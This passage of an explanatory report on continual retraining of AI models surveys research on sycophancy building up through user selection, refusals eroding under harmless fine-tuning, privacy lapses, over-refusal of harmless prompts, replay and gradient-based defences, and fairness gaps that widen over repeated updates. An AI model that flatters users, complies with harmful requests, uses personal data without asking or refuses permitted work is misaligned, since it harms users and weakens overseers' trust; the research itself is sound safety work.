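Suppose 1% of a model's responses are harmful in a way that takes a month to show, and each update raises the odds of such a response by 2%. The first update raises the rate from 1% to 1.02%, a change too small for any ordinary test to detect. After 144 updates, the rate is about 15%.

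A single monthly update that trained just as hard on the same reward would also reach 15%, and users would get the whole increase at once. The danger depends more on how far the model can move before anyone sees the harm than on the number of versions. A developer could keep the five-hour interval and limit the total movement, for instance by applying the usual training penalty to the distance from a month-old version instead of the latest one. This would also slow useful improvements that need a large change, so it makes more sense for a product that gives personal advice than for one that completes lines of code.

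Frequent updates also make harms that develop slowly harder to trace. Someone who has become dependent on a chatbot over a month may have talked to dozens of versions, and the developer may not be able to tell from the logs which of them contributed. By then, the developer has also trained later versions on people's reactions to the faulty ones.

### Hidden rewards in slow cycles

Retraining less often does not remove the influence of users' choices. Corrêa and colleagues describe a feedback loop that can take a year or more, in which people post some of a model's output online and the developer of the next model trains on text gathered from the web. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 partly on web text published after the release of GPT-3. People are more likely to share a travel plan that works than one that fails. Their choices about what to share act as a hidden reward, by the same argument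 that links kept responses to REINFORCE, even if the developer never records a click.

In the planning experiment, where a checking program stood in for users, the model attempted 1,000 puzzles of each kind in every round. The table gives the average number it solved over three runs.

| Puzzle | Original model | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks) | 52 | 154 |
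| Rovers (planning the work of Mars robots) | 41 | 206 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to their places) | 33 | 97 |

The gains were large relative to the starting point, but the final models still failed on about 80% or more of the puzzles. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Later versions also found longer solutions. In Blocksworld, the original model mostly produced plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth version produced many of up to 35.

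Selection accounted for most of the gain. When the team trained on every Blocksworld attempt, right or wrong, the fifth version solved only 79 puzzles, about half as many as the version trained on selected solutions, despite learning from 4,017 examples instead of 356. Training repeatedly on a model's own output can cause model collapse, in which the output loses its variety, but the team saw no clear sign of this in runs of up to ten rounds.

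For each round, Corrêa and colleagues went back to the original model and trained it on the best successful solutions from all earlier versions. Improvements still accumulated through the data. The same could happen with sycophancy. In the earlier worked example, restarting from the original model held agreement at 54%, because each round applied the same reward to the same starting point. But if users are 2.7 times as likely to keep a response that agrees with them as one that corrects them, and each restarted model learns to copy the responses they kept from the latest version, agreement would rise to 54%, 76% and 90%, as it did without restarts. A developer who restarts to prevent a build-up also needs to check which version produced the training examples.

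Corrêa and colleagues warn that selection by users could push a model in the opposite direction from its safety training, and that the biases of whoever does the selecting could build up over successive versions. Their experiment tested neither claim. The checking program accepted only valid plans, so flattery could not get a response accepted, and the team measured planning ability, not safety. The results are good evidence that selection can change a model substantially within a few rounds, but they do not show that selection by people makes a model less safe. Testing that would require having people choose which responses to keep and measuring safety after every round.

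## Loss of safety training during ordinary updates

An update can weaken a model's refusals even when its training data is harmless and no user has rewarded bad behaviour. Fine-tuning a chatbot on maths problems, for instance, may make it more willing to help with fraud. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a model learns something new.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

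Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce

average of −log π(response | prompt) over the new examples.

If none of the new prompts is a dangerous request, the model's answers to dangerous requests don't affect this average. A change to the weights that improves the maths answers therefore scores the same whether or not it weakens refusals. Because the same weights produce both kinds of answer, a change that improves one can easily affect the other.

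Most abilities other than refusal get some protection during an update, because almost any training example calls for correct grammar and general knowledge. Refusals may also be unusually fragile, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed reasons. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a response, or depend on a small share of the weights. Models also tend to drift back towards their behaviour from pretraining, the much larger first stage of training on general text.

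*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that training on 100 harmless examples could break a model's refusals while only mildly reducing its general ability. Training on a few safety examples restored the refusals. The model had apparently kept its internal representation of harmful requests but lost the connection between that representation and its output.

### The first well-known demonstration

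*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) brought the problem to wide attention. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used data from Alpaca and Dolly, two common collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the responses from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses that received the worst score.

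| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The loss of safety was consistently greater for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for the other categories. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally made the loss worse.

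### Several updates in a row

A retraining cycle applies many updates to the same model. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) imitated this by training two open models on three harmless tasks, one after another: completing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They tried all six orders and measured how many of 240 harmful requests each model complied with. The table shows averages over the six orders.

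| Model | Start | After one task | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% |

Both models ended up less safe than they began in every order, but most of the damage came from the first update. The effect of a dataset also depended on the updates before it. Llama's rate rose to only 10.4% when training on science questions came first, but averaged 47.7% when it came last. A developer who tests new data on a fresh copy of the model therefore cannot assume that it will have the same effect on a version that has already been updated several times.

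None of the study's five training conditions combined the three datasets in a single update, so the study does not show whether fewer, larger updates would be safer than many small ones.

The models also stopped refusing many harmless requests. Llama initially refused 72.4% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, but only 12.3% after three tasks with no protection. Users would welcome that change, so an A/B test could record an improvement while the model was becoming easier to misuse.

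### Losses that refusal tests miss

Besides refusing some requests, a safe assistant with access to someone's email has to judge what it may tell other people. For *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 office tasks, each with two equally effective responses. In one response, the assistant asked before using the person's emails and files, while in the other it decided for itself what to use. Deciding without asking was appropriate in those tasks.

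The team fine-tuned several models on each version, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and tested them on 493 unrelated scenarios about sharing personal information. Accuracy fell by an average of 70% of its original value in the models trained to act without asking, and by less than 1.5% in the others. The first group had apparently learned a general tendency to use whatever information was available.

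Ordinary conversations had a smaller effect of the same kind. After training on customer support chats or emotionally supportive dialogues, two smaller OpenAI models lost 17% to 24% of their accuracy on the privacy test, while their scores on a standard test of malicious tasks changed by 2% at most. Training on maths problems barely affected privacy. A product that retrains on its users' conversations is likely to collect many support requests and emotional exchanges. A developer who tests only whether the model refuses harmful requests could miss the resulting loss of accuracy on privacy.

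### When safety training lasts

Two studies found much less forgetting. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Safety here meant avoiding harmful actions, such as deleting important files when a user asks for more disk space. Plaut first trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, to be safer, and then trained them to be more helpful. The measure of how much safety survived was

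(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone).

For example, if the three scores were 1.84, 1.0 and 2.0, in the order first mentioned, the result would be (1.84 − 1.0) / (2.0 − 1.0) = 84%. The actual average was also 84%. Plaut suggests that safe and helpful behaviour overlap more in such tasks than in chat, where safety usually means refusing. However, all four models had scored poorly on safety before Plaut's training, so their developers' safety training had not carried over to these tasks.

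*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a maths answer is correct. In tests on five sets of harmful prompts, the safety of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights held steady or improved after this training.

The theoretical explanation uses the same covariance that determines whether training increases sycophancy. If safe and unsafe responses earn the same reward, the covariance is zero and the safety rate stays the same. The proof assumes that training reaches the theoretical optimum for each prompt. It doesn't account for how training on one prompt can accidentally change responses to another through shared weights, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

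The condition also doesn't hold for user signals such as Meta's heart reactions, which worked against valid refusals. A coding assistant rewarded for programs that run is closer to the case Cho and colleagues studied than a chatbot rewarded for thumbs-ups is.

### Replaying safety examples

A developer can reduce forgetting by including some old safety examples in each new round of training. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with others from continual learning, the study of how models can learn a sequence of tasks without losing the earlier ones.

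Researchers gave Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look suspicious. They then fine-tuned it separately on maths problems, Python programming and judging the tone of film reviews. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model complied with 66.0% of harmful requests after maths, 46.4% after programming and 6.2% after film reviews.

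| Method | How it protects safety | Harmful compliance after maths | Maths problems solved | Harmful compliance after programming | Programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | Keeps outputs on stored safety examples close to the old model's | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of a weight change that conflicts with stored safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
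| Refresh Learning | Mixes in stored safety examples, with a short unlearning step | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| Learning without Forgetting | Keeps internal states on the new data close to the old model's | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | Merges the weight changes from safety training and the new task | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | Penalises changes to weights that matter for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

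The three methods that stored safety examples worked best. Alssum and colleagues preferred DER, which minimises

loss on the new data + λ × average squared change in word scores on the stored safety examples.

The word scores are the numbers that a model assigns to each possible next word, and λ sets the strength of the protection. The stored examples amounted to 5% of the new data, or 250 examples for maths. The model trained with DER solved 110 of 500 maths problems, compared with 124 after ordinary fine-tuning, though chance could account for much of the difference. The drop was clearer with Refresh Learning on film reviews, where accuracy fell from 95.4% to 87.3%.

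Qi and colleagues had less success with a simpler version, in which they mixed 250 to 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share of responses with the worst score fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Using 1,000 examples worked no better than 250.

Replay can also make a model too cautious. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separately tested two ways to use stored examples: training the model on written safe answers, and keeping its outputs close to those of the original model. The table shows averages over three of their task orders. The harmless requests in it resemble dangerous ones.

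| Protection | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before the tasks | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| None | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Stay close to the original outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Train on written safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
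| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Keeping a model close to its original outputs also preserves its original faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused most of the harmless ones. Training on written answers nearly eliminated Mistral's harmful responses, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the harmless requests. Scores on the three tasks were similar with and without protection, so they did not reflect the extra refusals.

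The mix of stored examples also affects which requests the model refuses. In two task orders with Mistral, the researchers raised the share of harmless examples from 30% to 50%. The model's refusal rate on harmless requests then fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, but the rate at which it answered harmful ones rose by 1 to 6 points.

### Choosing training examples by their gradients

Some training examples damage a model's safety training more than others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to look for the more damaging ones. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's weights, and the gradient's size shows how far the model's current response is from the target.

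In one experiment, researchers trained models on 3,000 examples from the Dolly dataset, chosen either at random or because they produced large or medium-sized gradients. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 2.1% of harmful requests. Afterwards, it complied with 18.4% when trained on the large-gradient examples, 12.7% when trained on the random ones and 5.8% when trained on the medium-gradient ones. Many of the large-gradient examples were questions with very short target answers, whereas the model normally gave long ones.

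The resulting method works on one batch of training examples at a time. It first removes examples on which the model does unusually well or badly. Then it calculates a gradient for each remaining example and keeps the examples whose gradients are closest to the median size, so that a fifth of the original batch is left. Bach and colleagues tested the method on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights, training each on four tasks in sequence. In the table, harmful compliance is averaged over all four stages of training, and the task score over the last three.

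| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Harmful compliance, random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Harmful compliance, gradient selection | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Task score, ordinary fine-tuning | 59.1 | 46.5 | 54.2 |
| Task score, gradient selection | 60.9 | 46.4 | 58.1 |

The method needs no safety data, but it increases computation by 51%. Experiments support it, but it comes with no guarantee, and Llama's safety still declined substantially. Random selection also helped, so some of the benefit may come from training on less data.

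When a developer retrains a model to correct a fault, the useful examples are those the model currently gets wrong. These are likely to have large gradients, so the filter could remove the correction along with the harmful side effects.

### Updates with a mathematical guarantee

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a lower and an upper limit for each weight before an update begins. They choose the limits so that every model within them performs well enough on an earlier task. The developer can then train on any data with any method. If a weight ends up outside its range, the developer moves it back to the nearest limit.

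The guarantee covers average performance on the earlier task and depends on three main assumptions. The original model must already meet the standard. The performance measure must have a fixed minimum and maximum, as accuracy does. The test examples must be independent samples of the cases the guarantee is meant to cover.

Because the developer tests a limited number of examples, the calculation needs a safety margin. For an error rate between 0 and 1, the margin is

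√(ln(1/*q*) / (2*N*)),

where *N* is the number of test examples and *q* is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 examples and *q* = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, the developer would have to show that no model within the limits exceeds 6.1% on the test examples.

The experiments were small. For images, the team used a classifier with two small convolutional layers and one further layer, as well as the final layer of a larger model. For language, they trained a single layer to classify hate speech or sentiment, using fixed numerical representations of text from commercial models. The guarantees were useful at that scale, but the bounds become looser as a network gets deeper, which can leave the early layers almost unable to change. The method has not yet produced a guarantee for a chatbot's refusals. Even if it did,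 the assumption about test examples would fail when people invented new ways to ask for harmful help.

### How far this applies to leading laboratories

Most of these experiments trained models with 2 to 14 billion weights on one narrow dataset at a time, and many adjusted only a small set of added weights. Leading laboratories train much larger models on broad mixtures of data and usually include safety examples or safety rewards, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. Their updates are therefore more like the protected conditions in these studies, and the jump from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama is a poor predictor of their effects.

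Size alone may not prevent forgetting, however. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites a study in which models lost more knowledge and reasoning ability as their size increased from 1 to 7 billion weights. OpenAI had also safety-trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and the GPT-4o family before outside researchers weakened that training with harmless data. Their results show that the safety training was fragile, but not how well OpenAI protects it in its own updates, because the researchers could not use OpenAI's safety data or training process.

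Forgetting may have contributed to the extra safety violations in Meta's heart experiment, but so may the reward for hearts. It may also have contributed to GPT-5's regressions on disallowed content, but so may the many other differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5. A laboratory could test whether forgetting played a part by training the same candidate with and without its safety data, and could publish both sets of results. None of the studies described here makes this comparison for a laboratory's full training process.

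### Protecting safety in a retraining cycle

The best-supported precaution is to mix safety data, including harmless requests that look dangerous, into every round of retraining. A few hundred safety examples may be enough when a small model is trained on a few thousand new examples. Developers can also do the original safety training in a way that makes it last longer. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports some success with this approach on Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B. Neither precaution necessarily prevents harmful behavior that users reward, and safety data did little to prevent it in the experiment with simulated therapy users.

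Limiting how far the model moves from an earlier version helps only if the limit covers the behaviour that needs to be preserved. Bach and colleagues found that a general penalty for departing from the original model's outputs barely improved safety, while DER, which applies its penalty to safety prompts, worked well. The earlier version's behaviour also has to be worth keeping.

Restarting each update from a common base is a reasonable precaution, but the evidence for it is less direct. Llama's average harmful compliance was 23.2% after one task and 33.5% after three, which suggests that successive updates add to the damage. But a restarted model must train on all the accumulated data in one longer round, and none of these studies compared the two approaches. Restarting also lets the developer repeat the safety training after the new tasks each time. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite an experiment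 by Ung and others in which safety suffered more when task training came after safety training than when it came before.

Each candidate needs the full set of safety tests again, whichever method the developer uses. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that passing tests before an update cannot guarantee that a model will be safe after it. The researchers built the fragile models in their experiments on purpose, so the experiments do not show how common such fragility is. The ordinary fine-tuning experiments are reason enough to retest. They also show that the tests should cover privacy and unnecessary refusals, even for an update that was only meant to improve the model's maths.

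## How repeated retraining can widen gaps between groups

An update can make a model better for most people and worse for a few. Standard training minimises the average error, and a small group contributes little to that average. Speech recognisers, for example, can be very accurate overall but still make many mistakes with minority accents. If poorly served users leave and the developer retrains on data from those who remain, the gap can grow from one version to the next.

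### How a badly served group shrinks

People whom a product serves badly are more likely to stop using it. Their group then supplies less of the next training set, the next model serves the group worse, and more of its members leave. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe this loop with an equation for the number of users in each group:

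users next round = users this round × ν(*R*) + *b*

Here *R* is the group's average loss, a measure of how badly the model serves that group, such as the error rate. The function ν gives the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and *b* is the number of newcomers.

In one simulation, two groups each started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 new users per round. The share of users who left equalled the error rate. The model separated points into two classes with a straight line. One line worked well for both groups, but the best line for either group alone was right only half the time for the other.

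The first models were about equally accurate for both groups. Then chance differences in accuracy left one group with slightly fewer users, so the next model fitted the other group a little better. In most runs, the shrinking group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds. By round 500, that group supplied almost none of the data.

Each group gained the same number of newcomers every round, but this did not restore the balance. According to the equation, a group with a 50% error rate levels off at 2,000 users, because 1,000 leave and 1,000 arrive each round. A group that the model always classifies correctly loses nobody, so it would have about 500,000 users after 500 rounds.

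### When equal treatment is unstable

A simpler example shows when a small difference will grow. Suppose the model gives every user the same number, θ. Half of the users want −1 and half want 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between θ and the number they want. The average loss is lowest at θ = 0, where both groups have a loss of 1. In Hashimoto and colleagues' example, the share of users who stay is e^−loss, which is about 37% when the loss is 1.

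With 1,000 newcomers per group in each round, each group holds steady at about 1,582 users. Suppose that by chance 1,614 users want −1 and 1,550 want 1. Retraining moves θ to −0.02. The larger group's loss falls to 0.96 and the smaller group's rises to 1.04, so 38.3% of the larger group stay but only 35.3% of the smaller one. In the next round the groups have 1,618 and 1,547 users. The difference has grown from 64 to 71 users, and it will keep growing by about 10% a round at first.

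Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general test for this. When groups are equal in size and equally well served, the balance is unstable if

effect of group sizes on losses > number of groups × share who leave / sensitivity of users to loss.

The left side measures how much retraining changes the groups' losses when their shares of the data change. In the example, moving 1% of all users from one group to the other changes each group's loss by 0.04, so the rate is 0.04 / 0.01 = 4.

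Small differences start to grow when that effect exceeds the right side, which here is 2 × 0.63 / 0.37, or about 3.4. The 0.63 is the share of users who leave each round and are replaced by newcomers. Newcomers arrive in equal numbers whatever the model does, so high turnover pulls the groups back towards equality. The 0.37 is the rate at which the share of users who stay falls as the loss rises, so the balance is less stable when users react more strongly to poor service.

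Since 4 is more than 3.4, any small difference grows until the model serves only one group. If the loss is the distance instead of its square, θ jumps to −1 as soon as more than half of the users want −1. In that case, no pattern of user behaviour can make the fair answer stable.

The average loss improves throughout this process.

| Share of users who want −1 | Model's choice, θ | Loss of the larger group | Loss of the smaller group | Average loss |
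|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | −0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | −0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 99% | −0.98 | 0.0004 | 3.92 | 0.04 |

Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, point out that overall accuracy can rise when users leave a group the model serves less well, because that group then counts for less in the average. This can happen even if the model does not change. Suppose a product is 95% accurate for one group and 75% for another of equal size, for an average of 85%. If most of the second group leaves and it falls to 10% of users, the average rises to 93%. A developer can avoid being misled by giving each group a fixed weight in the average and tracking how many users each group has.

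### Training for the worst-served users

Hashimoto and colleagues propose using distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to train for the worst-served part of the data. DRO minimises the highest average loss that could result from reweighting the examples within a limit. The developer sets this limit by choosing the smallest share of users that a protected group might make up. Developers do not need to know who belongs to which group, which matters because many products do not collect that information.

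In practice, training minimises

average of max(loss − η, 0)²,

where η is a threshold. Examples with a loss below the threshold count for nothing, and the rest count by the square of the excess. If η is 0.5, examples with losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5 contribute 0, 0.04 and 1. The worst example contributes 25 times as much as the middle one, compared with about twice as much in standard training.

DRO kept accuracy at about 80% throughout the line-drawing simulation. When one group made up only 1% of the data, the model was still right for that group 75% of the time.

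Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on people, with a program that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained ten versions on 366,361 tweets, using standard training or DRO and varying the share of tweets in African-American English from 10% to 90%. Then 1,000 paid online workers each copied ten tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English with the help of one version. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the program.

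The team used these answers to simulate many rounds of retraining. DRO raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, while the majority's figures fell slightly. That increase in retention halves the share who leave, so a group with 1,000 newcomers a round would level off at about 6,700 users instead of 3,300.

The workers were copying other people's tweets and may not have spoken the dialect. They also only said whether they would stay or leave, rather than actually doing so. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the training method changes how useful the program is for each kind of text, but weaker evidence of how many real users would leave.

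DRO has several costs besides the slightly worse service for the majority:

- Training may focus on the wrong examples. A mislabelled example or a hostile user's message can have a high loss, just like an example from a neglected group. DRO could, for example, have given extra weight to the users who tried to provoke BlenderBot 3.
- The worst-served users may not match any group that the developer has a duty to protect. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, criminal justice and admissions for this reason.
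- The guarantee that a group will not shrink too far holds only if the worst-case loss stays below a certain level. That level depends on how users react to bad service, which a developer can seldom check.

### Fairness rules and the reasons people leave

A developer who does know which groups users belong to could instead require equal treatment in every update. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) shows that this can fail to keep a group, or even drive it away, if the rule equalises the wrong thing.

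Zhang and colleagues studied a system that accepts anyone whose score is above their group's threshold. A common fairness rule, statistical parity, requires the same acceptance rate in both groups. Choosing one group's threshold therefore determines the other's, so the system cannot use the most accurate threshold for each group. The pair of thresholds that minimises total errors favours the larger group. If people leave because of errors, the smaller group shrinks, and the next pair of thresholds favours the larger group even more. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, once the balance between the groups starts to shift, it keeps shifting in the same direction.

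In the long run, the ratio between the groups becomes

(newcomers in A / newcomers in B) × (share of B who leave / share of A who leave).

For example, if each round both groups gain the same number of newcomers but 10% of group A and 30% of group B leave, group A will end up three times as large as group B.

The ratio between two groups of users stays the same as their ratio among newcomers only if both groups leave at the same rate. When people leave because of errors, the developer should equalise error rates. When they leave because the system rejects them, as loan applicants might, equal acceptance rates would work better. In simulations where people left because of errors, equal error rates preserved the balance. Statistical parity and two other common rules led to a user base made up mostly of one group, in some cases even when the other group had more newcomers.

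Zhang and colleagues note that people probably leave for a mixture of reasons, and that developers seldom know all of them. They simulated all the departures in their study, including those in a test on real census data. Equal error rates alone are also not enough. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) point out that a gap can narrow because one group gets worse service, without the other benefiting.

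### Decisions that determine what gets recorded

A gap can persist or grow even if nobody leaves, because a system's decisions often determine which outcomes its developer sees. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan. In the lending model that Creager and colleagues analyse, a customer's credit score rises after repayment, falls after default, and stays the same if the bank refuses to lend, so a rejected applicant cannot improve it.

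Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. Its model estimates that chance at 80% for group A, when it is really 60%, and at 60% for group B, when it is really 80%. The bank lends to group A, many borrowers default, and retraining corrects the estimate. The bank never lends to group B, so it has no repayment data from that group, and the estimate stays too low after retraining.

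Lum and Isaac described a similar problem in predictive policing in 2016. Police record more crime where they patrol more. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but one happened to have a few more recorded incidents last year. If a model sends most patrols there, officers will record more incidents there this year. Retraining on those records will strengthen the original prediction, even though both districts still have the same amount of crime.

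Doctors decide which hospital patients to test, and therefore which patients have test results. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated an update that added laboratory results to a model predicting which emergency patients a hospital would admit. They used records of 78,475 visits and put the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk of admission on an alert list. For comparison, they also retrained the model without the new results.

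| Share of admitted patients without lab results who made the list | Retrained on the old inputs | Updated with lab results |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| Second hospital | 22.6% | 4.9% |

The update caught more of the admitted patients overall, so an average would have shown an improvement. The loss among patients without lab results appeared in every race, age, sex and insurance group the team checked at the first hospital. The loss disappeared when the researchers replaced the lab results with random numbers, which suggests it arose because the real results were informative. Setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results restored most or all of the lost alerts with almost no downside.

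The study covered a single update. If the model were retrained repeatedly, patients who drop off the list might wait longer for tests, so later models would have even less information about people like them.

A model can also keep outcomes out of the records by helping to prevent them. If it warns doctors about a patient and they treat the problem in time, the records show that the patient stayed well. A later model trained on those records could learn that the warning signs are harmless. Michigan Medicine's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes research finding that using models to adjust care can undermine the assumptions behind those models and others, often for the worse.

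The same thing could happen in a product that learns from clicks. If Cursor Tab underestimated how useful its suggestions were to people using a rare programming language, it would stop making them and get no feedback that could correct the mistake. A developer could reduce this risk by occasionally showing a suggestion that the model would have held back, which is one use of the randomness that Sculley and colleagues recommended. A bank could likewise approve a few applicants just below its threshold. In medicine or policing, random decisions could do serious harm, so the developer would need another source of data, such as a survey or separate testing.

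### Models that label their own training data

Human labels are expensive, so developers sometimes let the current model label examples for the next one. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studies what happens when people also adapt to the model's decisions. Its main example is a college that retrains its admissions model every year on old data, together with last year's applicants labelled by the model and a small number of applicants labelled by people.

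In a small illustration, the college starts with four examples, two of them qualified. Four new applicants then improve their applications enough that the model accepts them all and labels them as qualified, although only three are. The college also adds two human-labelled examples, one of them positive, so seven of the ten examples are now labelled as qualified. The next model learns from this data that qualified applicants are more common, so it accepts more people.

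Xie and Zhang prove that the acceptance rate rises every round under their assumptions, while the share of qualified applicants can fall. If people label too few examples, the model eventually accepts everyone. In their experiments, people labelled 100 new examples for every 2,000 that the model labelled, and the acceptance rate tended towards 100% on several datasets.

They then considered two equally qualified groups, one of which the human labellers underrated. With ordinary retraining, that group stayed at a disadvantage until the model accepted everyone from both groups. Acceptance rates were then equal, but the model was useless for choosing students.

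A more careful labelling method slows the rise. If the model gives an applicant a 60% chance of being qualified, it labels the applicant as qualified with a probability of 60%, instead of always. This stabilised acceptance rates but left the gap between the groups unchanged. Better automatic labelling can therefore stop an error from growing without correcting the human bias behind it.

Requiring equal acceptance rates in every round did not necessarily help the underrated group in the long run either. The rule lowers the threshold for that group, so its members have less reason to improve their applications. Without the rule, the group could sometimes overtake the other. Xie and Zhang consider this lost chance a drawback, though the rule does keep acceptance rates equal in the meantime.

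### Evidence from deepfake detection

Most of the work above relies on theory or simulated users. Studies that retrain models on real data find more mixed results, but they too leave out how users react to each version.

Das, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Fake It*, trained a detector of AI-generated faces on 11 datasets in the order they became public. Each dataset contained images from a different kind of generator. They compared several ways to add new data, and after each step checked how well the detector worked for people of different ages, genders and skin tones. The training used only the labels "real" and "fake".

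The table shows how unequal the detector's accuracy was on images from the first generator. A score of 0 means equal accuracy for all groups, and 1 is the most unequal result possible.

| Training | Skin tone | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset only | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| All 11, keeping all earlier data | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| All 11, using only the newest data each time | 0.414 | 0.104 | 0.119 |
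| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 0.457 | 0.109 | 0.086 |
| DER++, a form of Dark Experience Replay | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.029 |
| SOYO, which learns separate settings for each dataset | 0.547 | 0.137 | 0.012 |

Keeping all the earlier data prevented the gaps from growing and gave the highest average accuracy, about 99%. Three other methods that did not keep all the earlier data also ended with wider gaps in all three columns.

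A method that preserved accuracy did not necessarily preserve fairness. SOYO finished with an average accuracy of about 93%, but its skin-tone gap was wider than when the detector was trained on the newest data with no protection. Dark Experience Replay was one of the best ways to preserve refusals in the experiments by Alssum and colleagues. Here, a variant of it kept average accuracy at about 88%, but the age gap more than tripled. A developer who stores old examples to protect one behaviour cannot assume that those examples will also protect smaller groups.

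Das and colleagues found that a shortage of data explained only part of the problem. Groups with little training data did make up a small share of the stored examples. But the training method SOYO also has to match each image to the settings for the right dataset. It did so less than half the time for the darkest skin tones and 50% to 60% of the time for the lightest, even though the darker group had more training data. Adding examples from a neglected group may therefore not be enough if the training method itself works worse for that group.

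### Evidence from medicine

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about old data in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*. They predicted which weeks would bring severe high blood sugar for 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes. They divided each of four datasets into six periods and compared ways to retrain from one period to the next.

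Retraining on only the latest period consistently widened gaps between groups defined by sex, age, and the education and income of the patient's carer. Retraining on the full history kept the gaps smaller and steadier, as did retraining on a random sample of the history no larger than a single period. This suggests that the variety of the older data mattered more than the amount, which is useful for developers who cannot train on everything. On some datasets, however, fairness traded off against overall performance.

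The largest study, *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), found no consistent effect. It covered 1,739,666 operations at hospitals for US military veterans. The researchers trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then compared the original models over the next ten years with versions they updated whenever the predicted risks no longer matched the results.

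| Prediction | Gap | Original model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
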